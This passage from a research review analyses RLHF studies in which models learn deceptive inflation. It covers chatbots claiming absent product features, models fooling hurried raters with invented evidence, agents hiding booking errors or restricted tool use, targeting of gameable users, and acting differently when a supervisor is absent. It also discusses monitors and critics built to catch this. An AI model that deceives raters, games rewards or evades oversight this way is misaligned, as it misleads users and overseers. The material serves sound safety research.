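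Besides being independent, the simulator has to be right more often than wrong in this example. If it were right only 40% of the time, the lie would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and training would reward it again. Other values would change the threshold.

To test a worse simulator, Liang and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the chatbot's own much smaller model, Llama-2-7B. Under PPO, utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, and the gap between rating and utility grew from 0.23 to 0.37. Both results were still far better than with immediate feedback. They describe the small model as less accurate but give no error rate alongside these results, so it is unclear how close the model came to the point where simulation stops helping.

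It is also unclear how much the large model had to simulate. In the first version of the paper, from January 2025, the system tells customers the true outcome. In the later version, Llama-3.1-70B simulates the outcome, but the figures for partial hindsight are the same. The simulator probably reads the product table, which already shows whether the product is suitable. If so, the main experiments came close to showing raters real outcomes, and only the small-model experiment provides evidence on whether inaccurate simulated outcomes are good enough. Simulating the effects of medical or financial advice would be much harder, because no table contains the answer.

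The paper's mathematical bound concerns a different limitation, namely how far ahead the rater can see. Suppose that the rater sees N steps of the outcome, that each step's reward lies between r_min and r_max, and that a reward one step later counts γ times as much, with γ between 0 and 1. The difference in utility between two chatbots, as estimated from those N steps, then differs from the true difference by at most

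γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is 18 when N = 0, about 6.3 when N = 10, and about 0.09 when N = 50. If the rater follows the Boltzmann formula, the same bound applies to the difference in value that drives each choice, so as N grows, the feedback approaches that of a rater who sees the entire future. Because the bound is a worst-case guarantee and assumes that the steps the rater sees are accurate, it doesn't explain why the small simulator worked. It also matters little for a television, since the customer learns almost everything on the first day.

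### Claims about present, absent and unknown features

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the chatbots trained in the hindsight study make false claims when they know the truth, and how often they do so when they have no information. The hindsight study does not show this. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

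They made three versions of each of the 1,200 shopping scenarios, changing only the chatbot's information about the cheapest product. The chatbot's table listed the feature the customer wanted as present, listed it as absent, or had no entry for it. They chose the cheapest product because the customer would be happiest to hear that it was suitable. Another language model then classified the chatbot's statement about the feature as positive, negative or uncertain. The results below are for Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF.

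| Feature in the chatbot's table | Positive claims before | Positive claims after | Negative claims before | Negative claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

After training, the chatbot claimed that an absent feature was present about two thirds of the time. The unflattering mistake of denying a present feature fell from 3.7% to 1.2% of cases. This one-sided change suggests that the cause was training on the approval of customers who cannot check the claims, rather than a growing tendency to misread the table.

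Positive claims rose by 64 percentage points when the feature was unknown and by 56 when it was absent. A statistical test comparing the changes in odds found that RLHF had a stronger effect for unknown features. The authors conclude that training amplifies deception most when the chatbot has no information. The theory does not obviously explain the difference, because the customer cannot see the feature in either case and would be equally pleased to hear that it is there. One possible explanation is that the chatbot was already less likely to contradict its table than to fill a gap in it.

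Liang and colleagues also tested whether the chatbot had become confused about the facts. They gave it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability of its first answer token as its internal belief. Its statements to customers had drifted much further from these answers than the answers had from the facts. The association between the facts and the chatbot's claims, on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means a perfect match, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. They interpret this as a loss of commitment to the truth, with knowledge of it largely intact. That is plausible, but training also shapes the multiple-choice answers, so they may not reveal everything the model represents.

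The table also shows how a rater's accurate belief can become outdated. If the three cases are equally common, the chatbot's table supported 73% of its positive claims before training and only 39% afterwards. A customer who had learned to trust the original chatbot would trust the new one too much, as in the main model by Lang and colleagues.

The experiment varies the facts and what the chatbot knows about them, but the customer sees only the price in every case, so it does not test the effect of changing what a rater can see. It also compares the trained chatbot with the model it was trained from, and the hindsight-trained chatbots would have been a better reference. Running the same three versions of the experiment on those chatbots would show whether hindsight removes false claims about absent features as well as guesses about unknown ones. *Machine Bullshit* uses the earlier study's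 chatbots and shares several of its authors, so it is an extension of that study, not an independent replication.

### Effects outside the training task

Training on one task changed the chatbots' performance on others. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on HaluEval, a set of questions in which a model decides whether an answer, a line of dialogue or a summary contains made-up information.

| Model | Questions and answers | Dialogue | Summaries |
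|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| After immediate feedback | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| After hindsight feedback | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Immediate feedback lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on both questions and summaries, while hindsight feedback raised it slightly on all three tests. The differences were in the same direction on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models choose true answers over common falsehoods.

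These results bear on whether inflation is limited to what the rater cannot see, because rewarding false claims about televisions may also make a model less reliable about facts that were not hidden. The HaluEval scores are consistent with this, but they measure how well a model recognises false statements, not how often it makes them. A more direct test would repeat the shop experiment and count false claims about features that customers could see during training.

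## Training experiments with raters who lack time or can be misled

The simulated shoppers in the hindsight experiments could not read the product table. Other raters can see the evidence but cannot use all of it. Someone with three minutes cannot read a long story carefully, and a weak judge may miss the mistake in a proof even after reading every line. Lang and colleagues cite evidence of deception involving raters with limited time as consistent with deceptive inflation, but their mathematics is about missing observations, and it isn't obvious that haste or lack of skill amounts to the same thing.

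### How haste and lack of skill fit the model

Limited time fits the theory fairly well if the observation is defined as what raters read rather than what is on their screen. A rater who reads a third of a story can't tell a true claim about the rest from a false one. But raters choose what to read, and a passage quoted in the answer can influence that choice. If the same rater would read different parts on different occasions, the observation is partly random, and Theorem 4.5 does not cover that case.

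Limited skill fits the model less closely. The observation function hides nothing, so the error must be in the rater's belief. The model allows this because none of its results require the rater to update that belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose a valid proof is worth 1 and an invalid one 0, and a judge who has read every line of an invalid proof thinks it 70% likely to be valid. The overestimation error is 0.7, and it could be the same if the judge had not seen one of the pages.

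The definitions and the theorem therefore still apply, but the prediction that inflation stays within what the rater cannot see does not. That prediction is sure to hold only if the rater gives no weight to explanations that the evidence rules out. This judge fails that condition, because it thinks the proof is 70% likely to be valid even though the text of the proof rules that out. Showing such a judge more evidence might not help.

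### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the second, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a set of programming problems. The program counted as correct if it passed every unit test, each of which runs the program on one input and checks the output. Each problem had 34 unit tests on average.

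The researchers fine-tuned two models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B for questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programs, and then trained them with PPO on one of three rewards:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments. Those people had worked without a time limit.
- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.
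- For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest unit tests and 0 otherwise.

They based the programming reward on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

Thirty-five people then judged the answers to 250 questions, and ten students judged the programs for 250 problems. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. They had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests.

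| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. After the model was trained on the task-specific reward, raters did worse than random guessing.

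These figures are enough to estimate the theory's two errors, E+ and E−. If a correct output is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, E+ is the share of all outputs that are wrong but accepted, and E− is the share that are right but rejected. The raters' error rate is E+ + E−, and approval minus correctness is E+ − E−. If correctness did not change, E+ rose by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points in the three settings. Approval rose too, so the trained models show deceptive inflation relative to the models they started from. The starting model is an acceptable reference here because training hardly made it more useful. The estimates are rough because they rely on single yes-or-no verdicts, so a rater's careless slip is counted as a false belief.

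Carelessness does not seem to explain the result. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Most raters got worse, including nine in ten of those who judged programs.

Raters' comments suggest how the models misled them. The trained question-answering model invented statistics and quotations that supported its answer, whereas the original model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or contradicted the answer. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 26.8% of the full test set, while the original model's program passed 58.3% but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so raters relied more on tests and less on reading the code.

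Raters also reported their confidence, which could have provided the measurement of belief that a test of the theory needs, but the payments encouraged overconfidence. A correct verdict on a program earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at 75% confidence, a wrong verdict earned $1 and $2 respectively, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater who thought the program equally likely to be right or wrong could expect $5 for claiming certainty and $2 for answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues warn against reading these confidence reports as probabilities.

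The study never varied the time limit, and the hurried raters did not supply the feedback used in training. It therefore shows that training on imperfect rewards can produce outputs that fool hurried people, but not that the hurry caused the model to learn this. Wen and colleagues list the lack of raters with differing abilities as a limitation.

### When the reward knew the right answer

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a perfect reward. The question-answering model earned it only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the unit tests. Raters then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions in each task.

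Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Raters' acceptance of wrong outputs also increased far less than it had after training on the imperfect rewards. On the programming task, raters became more confident and better calibrated. On the reading task, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure".

This comes close to an experiment on observability, because the starting models, tasks and training method stayed the same and most of the misleading behaviour disappeared. The programming half comes closest, because a reward for passing two tests is equivalent to an artificial rater who sees two results and trusts that any program passing both is correct. A reward for passing the full set is equivalent to the same rater seeing every result. Hiding most of the results from this rater produced programs that fooled people more often, as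 the theory predicts. However, the model that had to pass every test was also rewarded less often, because fewer programs pass them all.

The reading half is a weaker comparison. Wen and colleagues replaced the raters' judgement with an answer key that did not score the explanation, rather than changing what the raters saw by giving them more time or pointing them to the relevant sentences. People who knew the right answer would presumably still have preferred a clear argument for it, so the new reward removed that preference as well as the false beliefs. The explanations may have been unconvincing only because good ones were not rewarded. They do show that an accurate model can look worse than it is, which is the condition under which overjustification could be rewarded.

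A cleaner version would have two groups from the same pool of raters judge the same answers, one group with three minutes and the other with no time limit. It would then train a separate model on each group's judgments.

### A dispute over missing text

The International Conference on Learning Representations published the paper in 2025 and a critique of it in 2026. In the critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and prone to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that these experiments show how strong that incentive is in practice.

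Chandna and colleagues found two omissions in the code for the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received only the first few hundred tokens of the story. GPT-4o classified about 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened stories. A model that answered the remaining 12–14% correctly and guessed on the rest would be right at most about 57% of the time. The model in training already scored about 52% before RLHF, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that it learned to persuade rather than to answer correctly.

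The critics reproduced the original training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They noticed that their trained models almost always gave the same letter, A or B, whatever the question. They then gave the full story to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened or removed the story again.

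| Version | Story shown to policy | Story shown to reward model | Accuracy during RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Llama 2 | Start only | None | About 52% → 50% |
| Changed, Llama 3.1 | Start only | None | Stayed near chance |
| Changed, Llama 3.1 | Full | Full | 49% → 72% |

An earlier version of the critique, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original authors. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because people with little time cannot check every argument against a long text. They add that shortening inputs is common in popular training software, even if leading companies can afford to avoid it. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended. A reader objected that the paper had presented its set-up as natural, not as one designed to produce the behaviour.

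The reply is only partly convincing. The task-specific reward model imitated judgements people made without a time limit, and the raters in the final study could at least consult the passage. But a reward model that cannot see the story is useful for testing partial observability, because it is a rater with missing evidence. The policy's shortened input is a more serious problem. Lang and colleagues assume that the policy sees everything and so could act honestly if training rewarded it, whereas a model that cannot find the answer can do little except guess.

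The last two rows of the table change what the policy sees and what the reward model sees at the same time, so we cannot tell from them which change mattered. The critics did not test a policy that sees the full story with a reward model that does not. If that policy still learned to invent evidence, the facts hidden from the reward model would be a good explanation. If it learned to answer correctly, the original result would be due more to the policy's own lack of information. The critics also did not repeat the human study or the experiments with the task-specific reward.

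The programming result is more credible. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But the critics wrote in their LessWrong post that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming model, so the result still lacks an independent replication.

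### Failures aimed at a few users

Carroll had earlier co-led *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated chatbot users. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which learns from individual good and bad examples without needing pairs.

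In one of their tasks, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot mentioned the error, and in training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to continue as if nothing had gone wrong, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. This looks like deceptive inflation, but users could not see the error in any condition, so the experiment can't show that the chatbot learned this behavior because the error was hidden from them.

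In a second experiment on this task, GPT-4o-mini filtered the training data, removing conversations it classified as harmful. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk people out of making them, a less obvious way to avoid bad ratings.

Another of their tasks tests whether a policy can learn to misbehave only with the people who reward misbehaviour. Users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful desires, such as using drugs. "Gameable" users approved when the chatbot encouraged them, and the others approved of sound advice. The chatbot received background on each user, which indicated whether they were dependent and easily convinced or able to make their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and to behave appropriately with the rest.

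A calculation with invented ratings shows how small the overall incentive can be. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1. Giving everyone good advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and targeting the gameable users raises this only to 1. But in a conversation with a gameable user, encouragement scores 2 more than good advice, and the background lets the chatbot identify these conversations. A developer who looked only at average ratings would hardly notice the 0.04 gain. Williams and colleagues also found that this chatbot scored much the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

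This supports the theory's prediction that failures persist where feedback rewards them, but only by analogy, because gameable users differ from other users in their judgement rather than in what they can observe. They see the entire reply and approve of it anyway. Williams and colleagues likewise note that partial observability affects all users equally, while other weaknesses affect some more than others.

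They also report that harmful habits spread to related situations and often to quite different tasks. A likely explanation for both results is that the other 98% of users punished the behaviour during training, while nothing punished it in situations that training did not cover. If so, when an experiment hides one attribute from raters, inflation should be confined to that attribute only if the raters can check the others and mark down false claims about them.

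To target particular raters, a model also needs a clue about who is rating. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its output, so it can learn only what works on raters on average. If some raters can see the outcome and others can't, and the model can't tell them apart, it can't limit its false claims to the raters who are unable to check them.

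The study's main weakness is that its users are simulated. Williams and colleagues did not test real people, partly for ethical reasons, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions are unrealistic. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect is at least not limited to one small model.

### A newer model and a weaker judge

Later work is mixed on whether training on preferences makes models more deceptive in general. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studies "faking", in which a model answers a dangerous request with something that only appears harmful. A side analysis of six public Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 models finds no significant difference in faking between those trained only on examples and those also trained on preferences (p = 0.44). Six models are too few to rule out a moderate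 effect, and the analysis does not vary the raters.

More relevant evidence comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They trained a policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on difficult mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge. It saw the policy's whole written solution but not its private reasoning, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, slightly more than the policy could at first, but the policy soon overtook it.

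As training continued, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. Because the judge supplies the reward directly, its average approval estimates J_obs, and accuracy is J. The later policy therefore has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the policy at peak accuracy, so by the lemma it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Kenton and colleagues report that the policy learned to produce wrong solutions that the judge accepted, which points to deceptive inflation.

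They also varied the judge's ability, which Wen and colleagues had not done with their raters. When the judge was even weaker, the policy learned to exploit it faster. This is what one would expect if mistaken beliefs cause the failure, even when the rater has all the evidence and errs from lack of skill.

In another condition, the same judge also read a short critique before voting. A second copy of the policy wrote the critique and earned reward when the judge rejected the solution. This critic saw only the problem and the written solution, so it could point out mistakes but had no hidden facts to reveal. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate much longer, and the policy largely kept its peak accuracy.

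| Training condition | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the runs with a critic had a learning rate four times lower and used only about half of each batch to improve solutions. Both changes would also have made the policy slower to find ways to fool the judge.

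In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge was biased towards long arguments. More text alone did not help the judge, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words to keep the critic from fooling the judge.

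## Training experiments with agents that act out of the rater's sight

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web, buying products or running commands, and then report to the person who set the task. If one agent books the right flight, another books the wrong one, and both report success in the same words, a rater who reads only the reports can't tell which agent failed. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) makes the same point about language-model judges, which receive identical input whenever a fault leaves the final reply unchanged.

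Experiments with agents match the theory more closely than experiments with hurried readers or weak judges of proofs. The sequence s is everything the agent did and caused, and the observation O(s) is its report. The agent also receives its tools' output, so it often has information the rater doesn't. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that raters may score a report that admits to unfinished work below one that claims to be complete, but doesn't test this.

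### Three tasks with something to hide

Li and colleagues trained agents on three tasks to test their monitor, which reads the full record of an agent's actions. Based on the theory by Lang and colleagues, they expected the agents to deceive. The agents were Google's Gemma-3-4B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, all small by present standards.

In the role-playing task, the prompt casts the model as a professional and includes a private work log. For example, the model plays an accountant whose log records deliberately miscalculating a client's tax returns to trigger an audit. The client, who doesn't know this, asks why he was audited.

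In SearchQA, the agent searches the web to answer factual questions and briefly states its sources. It also has a tool called Insider Lookup, which returns the correct answer. According to its documentation, the tool is only for analysts and internal reviewers, and nobody may use it in the public search workspace.

In WebShop, the agent shops for a requested item among about 1.18 million products. Two restricted tools make this easier. Choice Oracle picks the best product and options from the search results, and Advanced Search queries the store's internal database.

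| Task | What the reward measured | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | A reward model's score for helpfulness and safety | Nothing: the model received the work log, the reasoning and the answer |
| SearchQA | Whether the final answer matched the correct one | The tools used and the statement of sources |
| WebShop | Whether the purchase matched the request and the price limit | The tools used |

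Li and colleagues measured deception separately from the reward. For SearchQA and WebShop, they counted uses of the restricted tools in the agents' logs. In SearchQA, they also counted "undisclosed use", in which the agent used the lookup but presented its answer as the result of an ordinary search. For role-playing, they used GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the agent admitted the act, made false statements, blamed other causes or made a harmful motive look innocent. Its judgments matched human annotations on 93.3% of 480 samples.

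### What training for success taught

The agents learned through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The table compares each model before and after training on the task reward alone.

| Model | Deception in role-playing | Lookup use in SearchQA | Undisclosed lookup use | Restricted calls per WebShop episode |
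|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 88.3% → 93.4% | 0.2% → 99.7% | 0.1% → 14.6% | 5.17 → 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.9% → 76.7% | 0.9% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 1.52 → 1.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.0% → 30.9% | 0.1% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 5.2% | 1.38 → 1.16 |

Li and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all three tasks, but their figures clearly support this only for SearchQA. In role-playing, deception fell in both Qwen models. Qwen3-8B admitted the hidden act in 30.9% of cases before training and 87.2% afterwards, although it still softened the motive in 61.7%. In WebShop, restricted calls fell to about one per episode, as one would expect if the agent had learned to consult Choice Oracle once and take its advice. Agents made almost no successful purchases without a restricted tool, but the untrained models already used these tools, so training did not create the behavior.

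The SearchQA result fits the definition of deceptive inflation. Suppose people value a correct answer from permitted search at 1 and everything else at 0. The true return J is the rate of permitted success, which fell from 33.2% to zero for Qwen3-8B. The apparent return J_obs is the rate of correct answers by any route. It was at most 33.3% before training and presumably close to 100% afterwards, because nearly every episode used a tool that returns the correct answer. The reward is too low for a permitted success only when the correct answer is worded unexpectedly. Apart from those cases, the whole gap between J_obs and J comes from overestimation.

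This inflation required hardly any lying. Qwen3-8B used the lookup in essentially every episode but concealed it in only 5.2%. In one published example, an agent gave another name for high-fructose corn syrup and openly cited the insider lookup as its source. The reward did not depend on the source statement, so it gave agents no incentive to either disclose or conceal the tool.

### A monitor that learns alongside the agent

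The remedy that Li and colleagues propose adds two more language models to the training. Each round has five steps:

1. The agent attempts each task five or eight times, and the task reward scores the attempts.
2. A monitor reads the full record of each attempt. It either reports no problem or makes an accusation, which must quote the agent's behaviour, quote the evidence against it and explain in one sentence why the two together show dishonesty.
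3. A program rejects any accusation whose quotations do not appear word for word in the record. A fixed verifier, Qwen3-8B, then judges whether the quotations support the explanation and gives a score from −1 to 1.
4. Training updates the monitor several times to earn higher scores from the verifier.
5. The improved monitor reviews the same attempts again. Training subtracts a penalty for each supported accusation from the agent's reward and updates the agent once.

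Li and colleagues prove that this arrangement leads to honest behaviour if the verifier is perfect, an honest policy is among the truly best ones, and the penalty is large enough. For a dishonest policy π and an honest best policy π*, the expected penalty has to exceed

[J_obs(π) − J(π)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)],

which is the extra advantage that π gets from errors in evaluation. In the SearchQA example above, this advantage is at most 1. Li and colleagues say that multiplying the verifier's score by any number above 1 is enough for such a task, but that assumes the verifier upholds every valid accusation with full marks. When they used Gemma-3-4B as the verifier, it upheld only 76%, so the multiplier would have to be above about 1.32.

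Their second theorem allows for an imperfect verifier, as long as its error stays below a fixed limit in every possible case. They report that all three verifiers they tried were within the limit. But they calculated the error from average error rates, and a verifier can be accurate on average but badly wrong about a particular kind of deception.

The method reduced deception in role-playing to between 6.3% and 9.4%, and use of the restricted tools to practically zero. Qwen3-8B answered 47.4% of the SearchQA questions correctly without the lookup, up from 33.2% before any training. A weaker monitor, Qwen2.5-3B, supervised the same model about as successfully.

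The error ranges for SearchQA are about as wide as sampling roughly 50,000 test questions would produce, so they don't seem to include differences between training runs. The WebShop percentages for the two smaller models are all consistent with a test of only 64 episodes.

### The comparison that is missing

The study does not compare agents trained on the same task by raters who differ only in whether they see the agent's actions. In role-playing, the reward model already received everything, including the confession in the work log. Li and colleagues argue that observability is still partial because a reward model of limited capacity may fail to recognise a subtle omission. But that would be a failure of understanding, and showing the reward model more would not correct it.

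SearchQA and WebShop hide the agent's actions from the reward, but the reward comes from a rule rather than a rater who could have beliefs or opinions about tools. If the SearchQA rule received the full log but still scored only the final answer, the agent would learn the same thing. To stop the lookups, the experimenter has to change what the rule scores as well as what information it receives.

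The nearest substitutes are two baselines with monitors that did not learn. Each monitor read the whole record, and training penalised the agent when the monitor found deception. One monitor gave only a verdict, while the other wrote accusations in the same form as the full method.

| Training | Lookup use, Gemma-3-4B | Lookup use, Qwen3-4B | Lookup use, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
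| Fixed monitor, verdict only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 37.0% |
| Fixed monitor, written accusation | 48.0% | 97.3% | 24.8% |
| Monitor that keeps learning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the middle rows, the agents often went on cheating in full view, but this is not clear evidence against the theory, because they had already completed training on the task reward and used the lookup almost every time. Under GRPO, a penalty that falls equally on every attempt in a group has no effect, since training only compares the attempts with one another. With lookup use at 99.7%, only about 1.5% of groups of five would include an attempt without it. These runs therefore test how easily a penalty removes an established habit, not whether the habit would have formed under a full view.

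Another baseline fits this explanation. Li and colleagues first taught untrained models to check their own reasoning for deception, then trained them on the task with a penalty based on those checks. These agents never used the lookup in SearchQA, but either their different starting point or their different monitor could be the reason.

The experiments show that access to the record isn't enough without a judge that can interpret it. Li and colleagues tested two variants in which the monitor still saw the full record. When they removed the check on quotations, the verifier upheld about half of the invalid accusations, though lookup use stayed at 99.9%. When they stopped the verifier from reasoning before it gave a score, it rejected 87% of the valid accusations, though lookup use stayed near 100%.

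The study shows that agents learn forbidden actions when the reward does not penalize them, and that a well-designed penalty can undo this. It does not show that hiding the actions from the rater is the cause. SearchQA could be used to test this by replacing the rule with raters who disapprove of the lookup. One group of raters would read the log, and the other would see only the answer and its sources. The theory would predict more undisclosed lookups from agents trained by the second group, because those raters can punish only the lookups that the agent admits to.

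### A supervisor who is sometimes absent

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models on a simple grid game called Absent Supervisor. The agent can reach its goal by a short path across a penalised square or by a longer detour. It can see whether a supervisor is present. The training reward includes the penalty only when the supervisor is present, while a second, hidden score measures whether the agent behaves safely regardless of supervision.

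Before training, the models scored near the minimum and showed no such gap between reward and hidden score. After training, two of three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model earned a reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. A 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, although its training had not fully converged. On these approximate figures, the gap is 15 points for both models, though Çağatan and Zhao describe it as narrower for the larger one.

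They explain the gap as a failure of exploration, in which the model finds the short path at once and never discovers the safe one. But the largest model may have learned to take the detour only when the supervisor was present. Its reward was close to the estimated maximum of 40, which would be hard to reach if it regularly incurred the penalty under supervision. This behaviour would match the theory's prediction that misbehaviour concentrates where nobody can see it. The averages combine episodes with and without the supervisor, so they can't show which explanation is right. Separate scores for each kind of episode would help, as would training an agent with the supervisor always present.

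The game also has no rater to deceive. The prompt doesn't mention that the square is forbidden, so an agent that crosses it may have learned only which path earns reward.

### Paying for claims that nobody checks

A more tightly controlled experiment uses single answers instead of agents. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked small models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check, or it could answer "correct", which was rewarded without a check. A model that called a buggy function correct was therefore always rewarded. Bottman and Oblomkov also built a logic task with the same structure.

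Let b be the reward for the unchecked answer, r the reward for a valid proof of a bug, and p the chance that the model's proof is valid. On a buggy function, bluffing gets b and an honest attempt gets pr on average, so training should favour honesty when pr/b is above 1. One of the programming models had a p of 0.735 before this training. With r = 1, it should stay honest if b is 0.5 and start to bluff if b is 0.9.

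This resembles the theory's prediction that behaviour switches at a threshold of belief, with b in place of the rater's estimate of an unverified claim. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven conditions, including one in which a model could decline to answer mathematics questions. They counted honesty as collapsed if it ended at or below 20%. This never happened in runs with a ratio above 1. It usually happened in runs below 1, though some runs slightly below 1 recovered because the model became better at finding proofs. When the researchers rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate, getting better at proofs no longer helped, and honesty collapsed in every such run below the threshold.

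In the logic task, either answer can come with a proof. When training rewarded only proven answers, the models stayed between 90% and 99.5% honest throughout. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing credit for what the grader cannot see. However, it changes the reward rule while leaving the grader's observations the same, and most real tasks have no such proofs.

The results also cast doubt on the theory's assumption that training finds the policy with the highest reward. On a harder version of the logic task, the researchers trained a model from the start at a ratio of 0.92. In three runs, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and it was still no higher than 47% after 160 steps. When they first trained the same model with generous rewards and then cut them to the same level, it stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs. The rewards ended up the same, but this time the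 model had become better at proofs before bluffing could become common. Whether an agent learns to exploit a rater may therefore depend on how good it already is at the honest alternative.

Rewarding proofs much more heavily caused a different problem. At a ratio of 3, the two programming models learned to report bugs too readily and recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct.

### What other agent developers show the judge

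Developers who train agents for practical use often base the reward on more than the agent's final message, usually to make the reward more accurate rather than to study deception. In *ZeroGUI* (2025), an agent learns to operate a computer by looking at the screen, and a judge receives every screenshot because success on some tasks can be seen only by comparing the screen before and after. In the experiments, wrongly rewarding a failure did more harm than wrongly rejecting a success. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) identifies partial observability as a weakness of judges for such agents and proposes a verifier that can use the computer to look for evidence.

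*ParaAgent* (2026) rewards answers using a language-model judge that assesses quality, faithfulness and utility separately, and it treats a "partial" verdict as a "no" during training. The judge agreed with people on faithfulness in 83% of 100 reference runs, but an agent trained on the judge's verdicts may produce answers that are harder to assess.

Other rewards check the outcome directly. The reward in *EnvFactory* (2026) combines a check of the database's final state with a comparison between the agent's tool calls and a reference sequence, since neither is reliable on its own. An agent can reach the right final state and still break rules along the way, which happened in 48 of the 58 perfect-scoring runs that *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses a judge to penalise each unnecessary tool call, which a reward based only on the final answer would not penalise.

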